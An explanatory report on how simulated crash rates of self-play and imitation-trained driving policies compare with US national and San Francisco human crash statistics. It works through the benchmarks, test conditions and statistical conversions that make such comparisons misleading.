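# Comparing the simulated crash rates of learned driving policies with national human crash statistics

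## What is being compared when a simulated driver is set against human drivers?

A driving policy is a computer program that turns what a vehicle observes into steering and speed commands. In current research the program is usually a neural network, which learns its behaviour through training instead of following rules written by an engineer. Much of the training takes place in simulation, because a policy that is still learning crashes often. Much of the testing is also simulated. After training, researchers count how often the simulated vehicle still hits something, and some compare the result with a human crash rate, which in the United States is about one police-reported crash for every 829,000 km of driving. The simulated crashes are counted by software that checks whether the rectangles representing the vehicle and other objects overlap, while the human rate is calculated from police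 files and roadside traffic counts.

### How a policy learns to drive

The networks can be small. The one trained in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) has about 50,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ten times per simulated second, it receives numbers describing the vehicle's own state and goal, the positions and speeds of other vehicles within 50 metres, and a sample of points along the nearby lanes and road edges. It returns one of 91 actions, each combining one of 7 acceleration levels with one of 13 steering angles, and the simulator moves the vehicle accordingly.

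There are two main ways of training such a network. In imitation learning, the network is trained on recordings of human driving until it gives high probability to whatever the human did in each recorded situation. Nobody has to define good driving, because the recordings serve as the standard. But when the policy drives on its own, small errors take the vehicle into situations that the recordings hardly cover, where the policy's next action is likely to be worse, so the errors compound. Researchers usually respond by adding more data, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes this need for recordings as the method's main drawback.

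Reinforcement learning can train a driving policy without recordings. The policy begins with random actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The reward can be as simple as the one Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) use, which is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The policy also needs traffic to practise in. In self-play, a copy of the same policy controls each road user. At first they all crash into each other, but as the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, which changes the task.

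*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Apple, applies this approach at a very large scale. In its simulator, GIGAFLOW, one network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a shared map. Each road user gets its own random weighting of the rewards, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a very few drive against the traffic.

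A weakness of self-play is that copies of a policy may settle on conventions that no human shares. A policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Researchers can add reward terms to discourage this, as the Apple team did, or combine self-play with imitation. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) combine them, using a penalty to keep the self-play policy close to a second network trained to imitate as little as 30 minutes of human driving.

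### Boxes on a map

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error and needs billions of steps of experience. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that photorealistic simulators such as CARLA, which draw the street as a camera would record it, run too slowly to be a good source of that experience. Fast simulators don't draw images. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at the robotaxi company Waymo and at Google DeepMind. It represents every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian as a box with a position, heading, velocity and dimensions. It otherwise contains only the colours of the traffic lights, the road and lane boundaries as sets of points, and the routes open to the tested vehicle. A collision occurs when two boxes, viewed from above, overlap at the same time step.

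*PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports training at 320,000 steps per second on one consumer graphics card, compared with about 2,000 for the earlier simulator Nocturne. GIGAFLOW simulates 7.2 million km of driving per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

A simulator that gives the policy the positions and speeds of nearby road users, perhaps with some artificial noise, does not test perception. A real car has to work these out from cameras, radar or laser scanners. Researchers have begun to address this. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes large-scale self-play from rendered images, and says that all earlier self-play results in driving were for policies that received lists of objects.

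### Nine seconds of recorded traffic

An episode is one simulated run from a starting scene to a fixed end. It begins from a scenario, which consists of a map, starting positions and goals. Researchers often cut scenarios from recordings of real traffic, and the most common source in this field is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how Waymo made it. The company's sensor-equipped vehicles recorded traffic in six US cities, and the researchers then searched the recordings for interactions such as merges, unprotected turns, and encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. From this much larger collection, they kept about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds, or 574 hours in total.

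The scenes cut from these segments last 9.1 seconds, or 91 steps at ten per second. *MotionLM* (2023) reports 1.1 million nine-second windows. Together, these would last about 2,750 hours, nearly five times the length of the recordings, so many of the windows must overlap.

The simulator turns a window into a scenario by keeping the map and placing each road user where the recording has it. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) uses each vehicle's last recorded position as its goal. The human driver got there in the time available, so in principle the policy can too, although the paper reports that labelling errors make roughly 2% of the goals unreachable. At the end of a test, researchers report the collision rate, which is the percentage of episodes, or of simulated vehicles, with at least one contact, regardless of the distance driven.

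Other tests use longer drives. GIGAFLOW's training uses variants of eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road in total, and its vehicles drive to goals scattered over the whole map. Tests like this can directly measure the distance driven between incidents.

### Who else is on the road

A collision rate depends heavily on the other road users, and researchers have three common ways of supplying them.

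In log replay, other road users repeat the movements that real people made around the recorded driver's car, so they do not react to the policy that replaces that driver. If the policy brakes where the recorded driver did not, the replayed car behind will drive into it. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) therefore report at-fault collisions, which a stated rule attributes to the tested policy, separately from contacts of all kinds.

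The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives the traffic some power to react. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it as a single-lane model to reproduce congestion on German motorways. In its usual form, the acceleration of a vehicle is

a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

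Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s\* the desired gap. The desired gap starts from a minimum s₀ and grows with the vehicle's speed, at a rate set by the time headway T, and with the closing speed Δv. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable rate of braking. On an empty road, the last term in the brackets is zero and the vehicle accelerates until it reaches v₀. When the gap is too short, the expression in brackets becomes negative and the vehicle brakes.

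The IDM formula sets only a vehicle's speed, so the simulator has to supply the path. Waymax keeps an IDM vehicle on the recorded driver's path, while nuPlan, another benchmark built from recorded drives, keeps it on the centre line of the lane. In both, the vehicle can slow down for a car ahead but cannot steer around it.

In self-play tests, copies of the policy under test drive the other vehicles. They can brake, swerve and give way, but they share its driving patterns, including any that would confuse a human driver.

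A policy's collision rate depends on how the other vehicles in the simulation are controlled. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues (2026), a policy trained by pure self-play had a collision rate of 1.0% among copies of itself and 2.7% in log replay. A policy trained by imitation on the full Waymo dataset collided more often among copies of itself (6.1%) than in log replay (4.4%).

### A crash rate for people

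A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. In the United States, these two figures come from different agencies, and both are largely estimates.

The human crash counts come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has a full count only of fatal crashes. It estimates the number of other crashes by scaling up a nationally representative sample of police reports, so the total excludes collisions that never led to a police report.

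The distance comes from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which relies on traffic counts and state estimates rather than odometer readings. According to FHWA's *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2022), states count passing vehicles for at least 24 or 48 hours, depending on how busy the road is. They should repeat the count at least every three years on the main roads and every six on most others, and adjust the old figure in the years between. Average daily traffic is multiplied by the length of the road section to get the distance, so a two-mile stretch that carries 10,000 vehicles a day adds 20,000 vehicle miles. For local roads, the states submit statistical estimates of the total.

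NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles. That works out to one crash per 533,000 miles (858,000 km), close to the 829,000 km that driving researchers take from the 2021 statistics.

### Why researchers reach for the human figure

A percentage score on a driving benchmark means little to anyone who does not know the benchmark. Even within the field, scores are hard to compare across benchmarks because each defines good driving differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA's scoring penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's ignores it. A comparison with human drivers is easier to understand, and it is also what a passenger or a regulator would want to know.

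The recordings behind the scenarios are full of human driving but contain almost no collisions. At an assumed average of 40 km/h, Waymo's recording vehicles would have covered some 23,000 km in 574 hours. At the national rate, a driver has one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, about 36 times that distance. A human crash rate therefore has to come from elsewhere, and national statistics are the easiest source. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the 829,000 km figure in parentheses, "for reference", next to their own policy's 3 million simulated km between incidents.

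### Four conditions for a fair comparison

Two crash rates show which driver is safer only if four conditions hold. When a condition fails, the comparison can make either the policy or the humans look safer than they are, depending on the condition, so it is not safe to assume that the errors cancel out.

Both crash rates should count the same events and cover the same kind of driving. Two boxes that overlap by a centimetre at walking pace count as a collision in the simulator, but the equivalent scrape in a car park may never reach the police. National mileage includes empty motorways as well as city streets, whereas Waymo's researchers chose their scenes because the road users in them had to interact. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a second human figure, one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, which shows how much such differences can matter. That rate is some 33 times the national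 one, so a policy could crash less often than San Francisco's drivers but more often than drivers nationally.

The comparison also needs enough data. Testing one vehicle in 10,000 nine-second scenarios covers only 25 hours of driving, or 1,000 km at 40 km/h. A driver who crashed a hundred times as often as the national average would still have almost a 90% chance of driving that far without a crash, so a crash-free test would provide very little evidence that the policy matches human drivers.

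Finally, a low crash rate in simulation has to predict a low crash rate in a real vehicle, with real sensors and among real people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that transfer to reality has to come before any claim about the physical world, and Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) call it an open question how far results like theirs carry over. Another billion kilometres of simulated driving would give a more precise crash rate for the simulator, but would not show how that rate relates to the rate on the road.

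## Which studies have made the comparison, and what did they report?

Few papers on learned driving policies compare their results with a human crash rate. Two that do came out in February 2025 and share an author, Eugene Vinitsky. Both cite the national rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, which one of them rounds to 800,000 km, and a San Francisco rate of one crash per 24,800 km, from a University of Michigan study of ride-hail drivers. Apple's GIGAFLOW vehicles travel further between incidents than either group of human drivers, while the vehicles trained at New York University do far worse than both.

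### Three million kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the GIGAFLOW policy on 1.6 billion km of self-play, or roughly 9,500 years of driving. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's figure of under $5 per million km, the computing cost less than $8,000. The team used eight maps from the CARLA simulator, which they stretched, skewed and mirrored to make 128 variants.

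The training traffic was more hazardous than ordinary traffic. Some vehicles had a reward that put little weight on collisions, up to 5% at times received no information about other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. For the long test that produced the headline figure, the team used the same simulator but changed many of its settings.

| Setting | Training | Long test |
|---|---|---|
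| Vehicles per simulated world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Random noise in vehicle motion | Yes | None |
| Weight of the collision penalty | Random for each vehicle, 0 to 3 | 3 for every vehicle |
| Weight of the red-light penalty | Random for each vehicle, 0 to 1 | 1 for every vehicle |
| Traffic lights | Random timing, some missing | CARLA's default system |
| Length of road users | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |
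| Width of road users | 0.8 to 3 m | 1.5 to 2.5 m |
| Longest episode | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |

The team also left some clearance between vehicles at the start and made each vehicle perceive itself as 10 cm larger on every side. The range of sizes in the long test excludes pedestrians, cyclists and full-size lorries. The paper does not say whether the vehicles with impaired sight or sudden braking stayed in the test.

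Most of these changes make a crash less likely, and the uniform caution probably matters a lot. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia examined the last tenth of a similar training run, in which the weight of the collision penalty also varied at random. In 49% of the collisions, at least one vehicle had a weight in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle. GIGAFLOW's long test had no vehicles with weights that low.

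Under these settings, a vehicle drove 3 million km on average before it hit anything or left the road. The paper gives this as 17.5 years of driving, which means driving nonstop at an average of about 20 km/h. Each episode lasted ten minutes, so 17.5 years amounts to about 920,000 separate drives, with an average of one incident among them. The paper does not give the number of incidents behind the average, so readers cannot calculate its margin of error.

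The two human figures follow in parentheses. The surrounding paragraph presents the case for GIGAFLOW as a traffic simulator and concludes that this is the first demonstration of "long-term robust traffic simulation" with independent agents on a varied urban road network. The simulated distance is 3.6 times the national figure and 121 times the San Francisco figure, but the paper does not calculate these ratios or claim that the policy is safer than a person.

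A reader who sees 3 million next to 829,000 will probably draw that conclusion anyway. *Self-Driving Cars Are Teaching Themselves*, a popular commentary from The Digital Speaker, includes "Outdriving Humans" in its full title. It presents an average as a guarantee when it describes machines that can drive "for 17.5 years without a single incident".

### One crash every 30 minutes

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) wanted simulated traffic reliable enough for testing automated vehicles. If simulated cars run into each other for no good reason, engineers have to work out whether a crash reveals a fault in the vehicle under test or only in the traffic. According to the paper, the two best entries in a 2024 Waymo competition for realistic traffic collided in 5 to 6% of scenarios.

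The researchers trained their own policy for a day on one graphics processor, which gave it 2 billion steps of experience, or about six years of driving. They tested it in 10,000 scenarios held back from training, each nine seconds long, with copies of the policy controlling up to 64 vehicles at once. They left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, and removed each vehicle when it reached its goal.

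On average, 99.81% of the vehicles in a scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. According to a footnote, these averages are over-optimistic because they include vehicles that start right beside their goals and hardly need to move. Without those vehicles, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. Because a scene holds many vehicles, failures affected a larger share of scenes than of vehicles. In 8 to 9% of scenes, at least one vehicle collided, left the road or missed its goal.

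The authors conclude that their vehicles crash "on the order of once every 30 minutes", which they describe as "well below human capabilities". Earlier in the paper, they give the two human figures and write that the best learned drivers in general still fall far short of the human rate. At 40 km/h, a vehicle covers 20 km in 30 minutes. San Francisco's ride-hail drivers go more than 1,200 times as far between crashes, so the conclusion holds for either human figure.

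GIGAFLOW's 3 million km is about 150,000 times as far as 20 km. In both tests, the policy drove among copies of itself and a collision meant that two boxes touched. Some of the gap must reflect skill, since the GIGAFLOW policy had trained on about 1,500 times as much driving. But the choice of test also matters a lot. When the Apple team ran the same policy in the Waymax simulator, in eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings with IDM traffic around it, it collided in 0.43% of them. That is almost exactly the rate that Cornelisse and colleagues found for their policy. Taken at face value, it is also about one collision every half hour.

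Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple reviewed all 187 of these collisions and held the policy responsible for only five, so the raw rate may well overstate how often the policy causes crashes. Still, that rate would have made the policy look far worse than a human driver. For their comparison with the human figures, the team instead used the result from their own simulator, with every vehicle set to drive cautiously.

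### Half an hour of human driving

In their later paper, Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) drop the comparison with human crash rates and ask whether a self-play policy can fit in with human traffic. A penalty keeps their policy close to an imitation network trained on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving. The self-play lasts 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and the whole process takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

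The main test is log replay in 10,000 held-out scenarios, with the policy controlling one car. A run counts as clean if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play and 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
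| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation of the full Waymo dataset | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

The main reported result is a fall in at-fault collisions from 2.1% to between 0.6% and 0.7% with 30 minutes to 3 hours of human data. This is also better than the result for a policy trained by imitation on the whole dataset. But with 30 minutes of data, the car left the road more than twice as often as before and the share of clean runs hardly changed, so the human data affected the type of failure more than the overall failure rate. With more data, the share of clean runs rose slightly, by little more than the margins of error.

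"Human-like" in the paper's title refers to the style of driving. Policies trained by self-play alone finished their episodes in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for those with the human anchor. On Waymo's measure of realism, which scores how closely simulated movements match recorded ones, 30 minutes of human data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725. The imitation policy scored 0.755 but collided more often, so driving that resembles a person's is not necessarily as safe as a person's.

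The paper's main text makes no claim about human crash rates. It leaves open how far its results apply to real roads, and it describes replayed and IDM traffic as proxies for coordination with people.

### An attempt to build on GIGAFLOW

The Tartu researchers name the 3 million km figure as part of their motivation. They eventually want to run a self-play policy on a real vehicle in their city, and set out to learn whether GIGAFLOW's general approach could serve that goal, not to match its scores. They used the PufferDrive simulator and a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, and trained two networks, each about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's. Each trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. In that time the simpler network gathered 630 years of driving experience, and the other, a Transformer, gathered 57 years.

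Both networks scored well below GIGAFLOW on CARLA's benchmarks. The driving score has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. Over three sets of routes, GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99, and the Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30.

Collisions with other road users explain little of this gap. The Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, with 16 such collisions across all the tests. It lost points mainly by running red lights and stop signs, leaving its route and getting stuck. The researchers examined 110 of the red-light violations and attributed about 84% of them to a difference in rules. In these cases, the light had changed after the vehicle crossed the line, which CARLA penalizes and their own simulator does not. In the other 16%, the stop line covered only the lane entering the junction,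 and the policy drove around it through the oncoming lane. GIGAFLOW also had an advantage on these routes because it had trained on variants of CARLA's maps.

The Waymax results are more informative about collisions. The Transformer collided in 2.20% of the scenes and the simpler network in 4.32%, which is five and ten times GIGAFLOW's rate. The Tartu paper describes its collision and off-road rates as "too high for real-world use" and does not compare them with human crash rates.

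These results don't refute GIGAFLOW's 3 million km figure, because the Tartu team used a different map, smaller networks and much less simulated driving, and did not report a comparable long test. They do show that self-play on a realistic map does not by itself produce a driver as reliable as GIGAFLOW, even after hundreds of simulated years of driving.

### Scores above the human driver

Some more recent papers compare a policy with humans by benchmark score. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play policy from Applied Intuition that scores 94.19 out of 100 on a standard nuPlan test, just above GIGAFLOW's 93.8. A replay of the recorded human drives scores 82.05. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) reports a score of 95.3 on another benchmark, NAVSIM, "surpassing the human driver (94.8)". A companion policy from the same project also scores higher than the human replay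 on nuPlan.

These scores combine safety with other qualities such as progress and comfort, so a policy can gain on the human's score without being any safer. The nuPlan comparison is also questionable because the replayed human scores only 85.7 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 99.0 for TerraZero, even though recordings of real traffic contain hardly any crashes.

The replay itself probably causes these collisions. In this test, IDM vehicles replace the recorded traffic, and their positions soon differ from those of the real cars. A person would notice and brake, but the replayed car stays on its recorded path and hits them. A policy that beats this "human" has therefore beaten a driver that can't react to the vehicles around it. Wu and colleagues list the replay only as a reference and exclude it when they mark the best scores.

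DriveZero's result on a third benchmark, HUGSIM, also gives reason for caution. HUGSIM shows the policy photorealistic camera images that change according to how it drives. Xiaomi EV reports a record score of 46.6 out of 100. The best policy in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* completes about half of the HUGSIM route on average. That paper does not compare its results with human crash rates.

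### What companies claim

PlusAI, which develops self-driving lorries, makes the most explicit claim of better-than-human safety. Its March 2026 statement, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, says the safety of its SuperDrive system's driving "is now moving beyond human capability". The company attributes this to the system's training, which starts from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving and continues in self-play simulations of lorries and cars on motorways. PlusAI deliberately makes these simulations harder, for example by having 60% of the vehicles attempt a lane change at the same time.

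PlusAI gives no crash rate for SuperDrive, simulated or real, and no human rate for comparison. The Apple team, by contrast, published numbers but did not claim to have surpassed human drivers. PlusAI's claim is also vague, because "moving beyond" could mean that the system has passed the human level or is approaching it. Testing the claim would require the crash rate of human lorry drivers on the same motorways, and neither of the figures that the academic papers cite is suitable.

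In the same statement, PlusAI writes more cautiously that even the smartest learning system "isn't a safety case on its own". A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe. SuperDrive therefore has a separate layer of software that checks each path from the learned policy for collisions and other basic faults before the lorry follows it.

Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another developer of automated vehicles, gives its simulator a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on the company's own method of comparing a vehicle's driving in simulation with its driving in the real world. The score does not measure how often the vehicle crashes, and a simulator could reproduce ordinary driving almost perfectly but still misrepresent the rare moments before a crash. In the same article, the safety researcher Philip Koopman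 objects to AI systems being trained and tested against other AI systems, asking, "Where's the ground truth?" Waymo points to its safety record over 127 million miles of driving on public roads with no human at the wheel.

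## How does a collision percentage become a crash rate per mile?

Two steps turn a collision rate, which is a share of episodes, into a distance between collisions, the inverse of a crash rate:

time between collisions = episode length ÷ collision rate

distance between collisions = time between collisions × average speed

If the distance driven per episode is known, dividing it by the collision rate gives the same answer in one step. However, papers often omit the inputs, and the result can change a thousandfold depending on what is counted.

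### Reworking the 30-minute figure

Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) report one crash every 30 minutes without showing the calculation, but their other numbers give the same result. Episodes last nine seconds, and 0.5% of the vehicles that had to drive more than two metres collided. Nine seconds divided by 0.005 is 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes.

That calculation leaves out the 0.6% of vehicles that left the road. GIGAFLOW's figure of 3 million km includes both kinds of failure, so a fair comparison between the two policies has to include both. If no vehicle did both, 1.1% of vehicles failed, and the time between failures drops to 818 seconds, or about 14 minutes. If every vehicle that collided also left the road, the combined rate would be 0.6% and the time between failures would be 25 minutes. The paper found no meaningful correlation between the two failures across the scenes where failures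 occurred, so the true figure is probably close to 14 minutes.

Calculating the distance between collisions requires a speed, which the paper does not report. The average speed in GIGAFLOW's long test, about 20 km/h, is a rough substitute. At that speed, the policy drives 10 km between collisions, or 4.5 km between failures of either kind. San Francisco's ride-hail drivers go about 2,500 times as far between crashes, and the average American driver about 83,000 times as far. The policy has about 160,000 collisions per million miles, compared with 1.9 police-reported crashes for US human drivers. Assuming 40 km/h instead would halve the policy's rate, which makes little difference to a gap this large.

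### One policy, several crash rates

The crash rate per mile depends much more on the choice of test and on which events are counted than on the speed. GIGAFLOW is the best example because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran one policy in several simulators and reviewed its collisions by hand.

The Waymax results include the number of scenes but not the distance driven. They describe the scenes as shorter than 100 m and report that the policy drove 7% further in total than the recorded human drivers. The conversions below assume 50 m per scene, an average of 22.5 km/h over eight seconds. Recordings from nuPlan suggest that this is about right. In those used in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the goals of moving vehicles are a median of 42 to 46 m from the start, with nine seconds to reach them. The assumption could be wrong by a factor of two, but an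 error as large as a factor of ten is very unlikely.

| Test and events counted | Result | Distance per event |
|---|---|---|
| Waymax, all collisions | 187 in 44,097 scenes | 12 km |
| Waymax, collisions and road departures | 0.84% of scenes | 6 km |
| Waymax, collisions judged to be the policy's fault | 5 in 44,097 scenes | 440 km |
| GIGAFLOW's long test, collisions and road departures | Total not given | 3 million km |

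The 0.84% is the difference between 100% and the policy's overall Waymax score of 99.16%. Once the policy has driven far enough, only these two failures lower that score. The 0.84% is the closest Waymax equivalent of the long test's measure, yet the two results differ by a factor of about 500,000. Depending on the row, the policy crashes thousands of times as often as San Francisco's drivers, about 56 times as often, or less than a hundredth as often.

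Applying the same conversion to human driving shows that the raw percentages are a poor measure of crashes. The Apple paper also lists a Waymax collision rate of 0.61% for the recorded human driving. At 50 m per scene, that would be one collision every 8 km, while San Francisco's ride-hail drivers go about 3,000 times as far between crashes. The people in the recordings cannot have been crashing that often, so nearly all of these "collisions" must come from the data or the simulator.

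A small experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) shows that slight position errors can cause such collisions. They replayed about 10,000 recorded human drives in their simulator. When the replay used the exact movements, the cars had no collisions. When it rounded each movement to the nearest one available to their policy, the cars ended up about 10 cm from their recorded positions on average, and 0.4% of them collided. By the formula, that is one collision every 38 minutes, close to the 30-minute figure for the policy trained in 2025.

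### What the conversion assumes

The formula assumes a constant collision risk of λ per second, so the share of episodes of length L that contain a collision is 1 − e^(−λL). When λL is small, this share is almost exactly λL, so dividing the collision rate by the episode length gives approximately λ. At a collision rate of 0.5%, this estimate of λ is off by about 0.25%.

The real risk is far from constant. According to the Apple team's review, 78 of GIGAFLOW's 187 Waymax collisions (41.7%) already existed when the scene began, because two boxes overlapped. Running the same scenes for 80 seconds instead of eight would not add any collisions of this kind, but it would spread the 78 over ten times as much driving. Leaving them out raises the distance between collisions from 12 km to 20 km.

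Short episodes can also make a policy look safer. Each scene begins with the car where a human driver had put it, usually at a sensible speed and with a safe gap ahead, and the policy has only a few seconds to make the situation dangerous. Some hazards take longer to develop. For example, a driver who misses a lane change may have to force a way across traffic half a minute later. A nine-second episode will hardly ever contain that whole sequence, and scaling up the results does not correct for the omission. GIGAFLOW's long test is much better in this respect because its episodes last ten minutes.

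The formula also assumes that every episode runs to its full length. In many tests a vehicle disappears when it reaches its goal, so it spends less time on the road than the formula assumes. In the 2026 study, the policy trained with self-play alone took 38 steps on average, out of a possible 90, and the policy trained with the human anchor took 64. In 10,000 log-replay scenes, the self-play policy had 213 at-fault collisions and the anchored policy had 62. The table compares three ways of converting those counts, assuming that the average durations apply to this test.

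| Conversion | Self-play only | Self-play with human data |
|---|---|---|
| Time per at-fault collision, nine-second episodes | 7 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Time per at-fault collision, actual durations | 3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Distance per at-fault collision, 50 m episodes | 2.3 km | 8 km |

Training with human data cut the policy's crash rate by a factor of almost six per hour of driving and 3.4 per mile. The factors differ because both policies drive to the same goals and nearly always reach them, so they cover about the same distance, but the policy trained without human data takes much less time. Multiplying its driving time by the other policy's average speed would understate the distance it drove. Because human crash rates are based on distance, it is more reliable to start the comparison from the distance per episode than from the time.

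The 30-minute figure has the same weakness, because those vehicles also disappeared at their goals. If they reached their goals in 3.8 seconds, as the 2026 self-play policy did, the time between collisions would be less than 13 minutes.

Calculations of the margin of error usually treat the episodes as independent, even though the nine-second windows in Waymo's dataset overlap and one awkward junction can appear in several episodes. The overlap doesn't necessarily change the average collision rate, but it makes a test look larger than it is.

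Repeated runs cause a similar problem. To study difficult traffic, Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) picked the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed the most other paths, and ran each policy ten times in every scene. The policy trained with 30 minutes of human data had an at-fault collision rate of 2.6%, with a stated margin of 0.4 percentage points, which matches the standard error for 2,000 independent runs. If all ten runs in a scene tended to end the same way, the test would be little more informative than 200 independent runs, and the standard error would be about 1.1 points.

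### Scenes, vehicles and crashes

The crash rate also depends on whether time is counted per scene or per vehicle. In the 2025 test, 896 of 10,000 scenes contained at least one vehicle that collided, left the road or missed its goal. Dividing nine seconds by 8.96% gives one such scene every 100 seconds. This looks much worse than a crash every 30 minutes because it counts each scene's nine seconds only once, however many vehicles the scene contains. The paper reports about 4.2 million controllable vehicles in 129,000 training scenes, or some 33 per scene, so each scene adds about five minutes of vehicle time. On that basis, a scene with a failure occurs about once per 55 minutes of vehicle time.

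Even a percentage of vehicles can be calculated in two ways. The first is to find the share of vehicles that collided in each scene and average those shares, so a collision in a scene with two vehicles counts five times as much as one in a scene with ten. The second is to divide the total number of vehicles that collided by the total number of vehicles in all scenes. For the training scenes, the 2025 paper appears to give both figures, 0.38% by the first method and 0.26% by the second, which convert to one collision every 39 minutes and one every 58 minutes. The second method is the right one for comparison with human crash rates, which divide total crashes by total distance, but the paper's headline results use the first.

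The simulator also counts collided vehicles, while the national figure of 829,000 km is the distance per crash. When two cars driven by the policy hit each other, the simulator records two collided vehicles, but the police would record one crash. If every collision in the 2025 test involved two moving cars under the policy's control, one collided vehicle per 30 minutes would mean one crash per hour of driving. The same correction may apply to GIGAFLOW's long test, because the paper describes the 3 million km as the distance that one vehicle covers before an incident. The distance per crash could be up to twice as long. The correction does not apply to log replay, where the policy drives only one car.

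Vehicles that barely move lower the percentage. Excluding them from the 2025 test raised the collision rate only slightly but almost doubled the off-road rate. This is consistent with about half of the vehicles being parked or waiting, since a stationary car cannot leave the road but other cars can hit it. Each parked car also adds nine seconds of apparent driving time but no distance.

The Apple team's baseline for Waymo's realism test provides an extreme case, because it keeps every road user still. Under this policy, 0.21% of the cars that had made the recordings were in a collision, the same share as under the GIGAFLOW policy. The two policies are equally safe when measured by collision percentage, but a crash rate per kilometre would be meaningless for the stationary policy because its cars cover no distance.

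Some researchers remove or separate scenes in which the recording car barely moves. *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which converts several driving datasets into a common format, dropped the Waymo scenes in which the recording car moved less than 10 m. *Learning Multiple Probabilistic Decisions from Latent World Model in Autonomous Driving* (2024) sorts Waymax scenes into five types, one of them stationary scenes. GIGAFLOW's Waymax test used the full validation set, so it presumably included some scenes in which the recording car never moved.

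### How many episodes are enough?

If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of crashes over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, so the relative error shrinks as crashes accumulate. Assuming 50 m per scene, GIGAFLOW's 187 Waymax collisions give a 95% interval of about 10 to 14 km between collisions. The five at-fault collisions give a much wider interval, from about 190 to 1,360 km. Even the upper end is far below San Francisco's 24,800 km.

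A test without any crashes needs a different calculation. If the true rate is one crash per D km, the probability of driving x km without a crash is e^(−x/D). This falls to about 5% when x is three times D, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A crash-free test of x km therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate higher than one crash per x/3 km, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

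GIGAFLOW's nuPlan result shows how weak such evidence can be. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the Apple team's review found it at fault in none of them. The paper describes scenes of up to 100 m, so the whole test covers at most 112 km. Even if all of the team's judgements are right, the result only excludes at-fault collision rates above one per 37 km.

Even 10,000 crash-free episodes of 50 m each add up to only 500 km of driving. That is enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, only crash rates above one per 167 km. To show with the same confidence that the policy crashes no more often than the national rate of one crash per 829,000 km, it would have to drive about 2.5 million km, or 50 million episodes, without a crash.

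The requirement grows if the policy crashes during the test, as the following table shows. The last column assumes 50 m per episode.

| Crashes during the test | Distance needed to beat San Francisco's rate | Distance needed to beat the national rate | Episodes needed to beat the national rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74,000 km | 2.5 million km | 50 million |
| 1 | 118,000 km | 3.9 million km | 79 million |
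| 2 | 156,000 km | 5.2 million km | 104 million |
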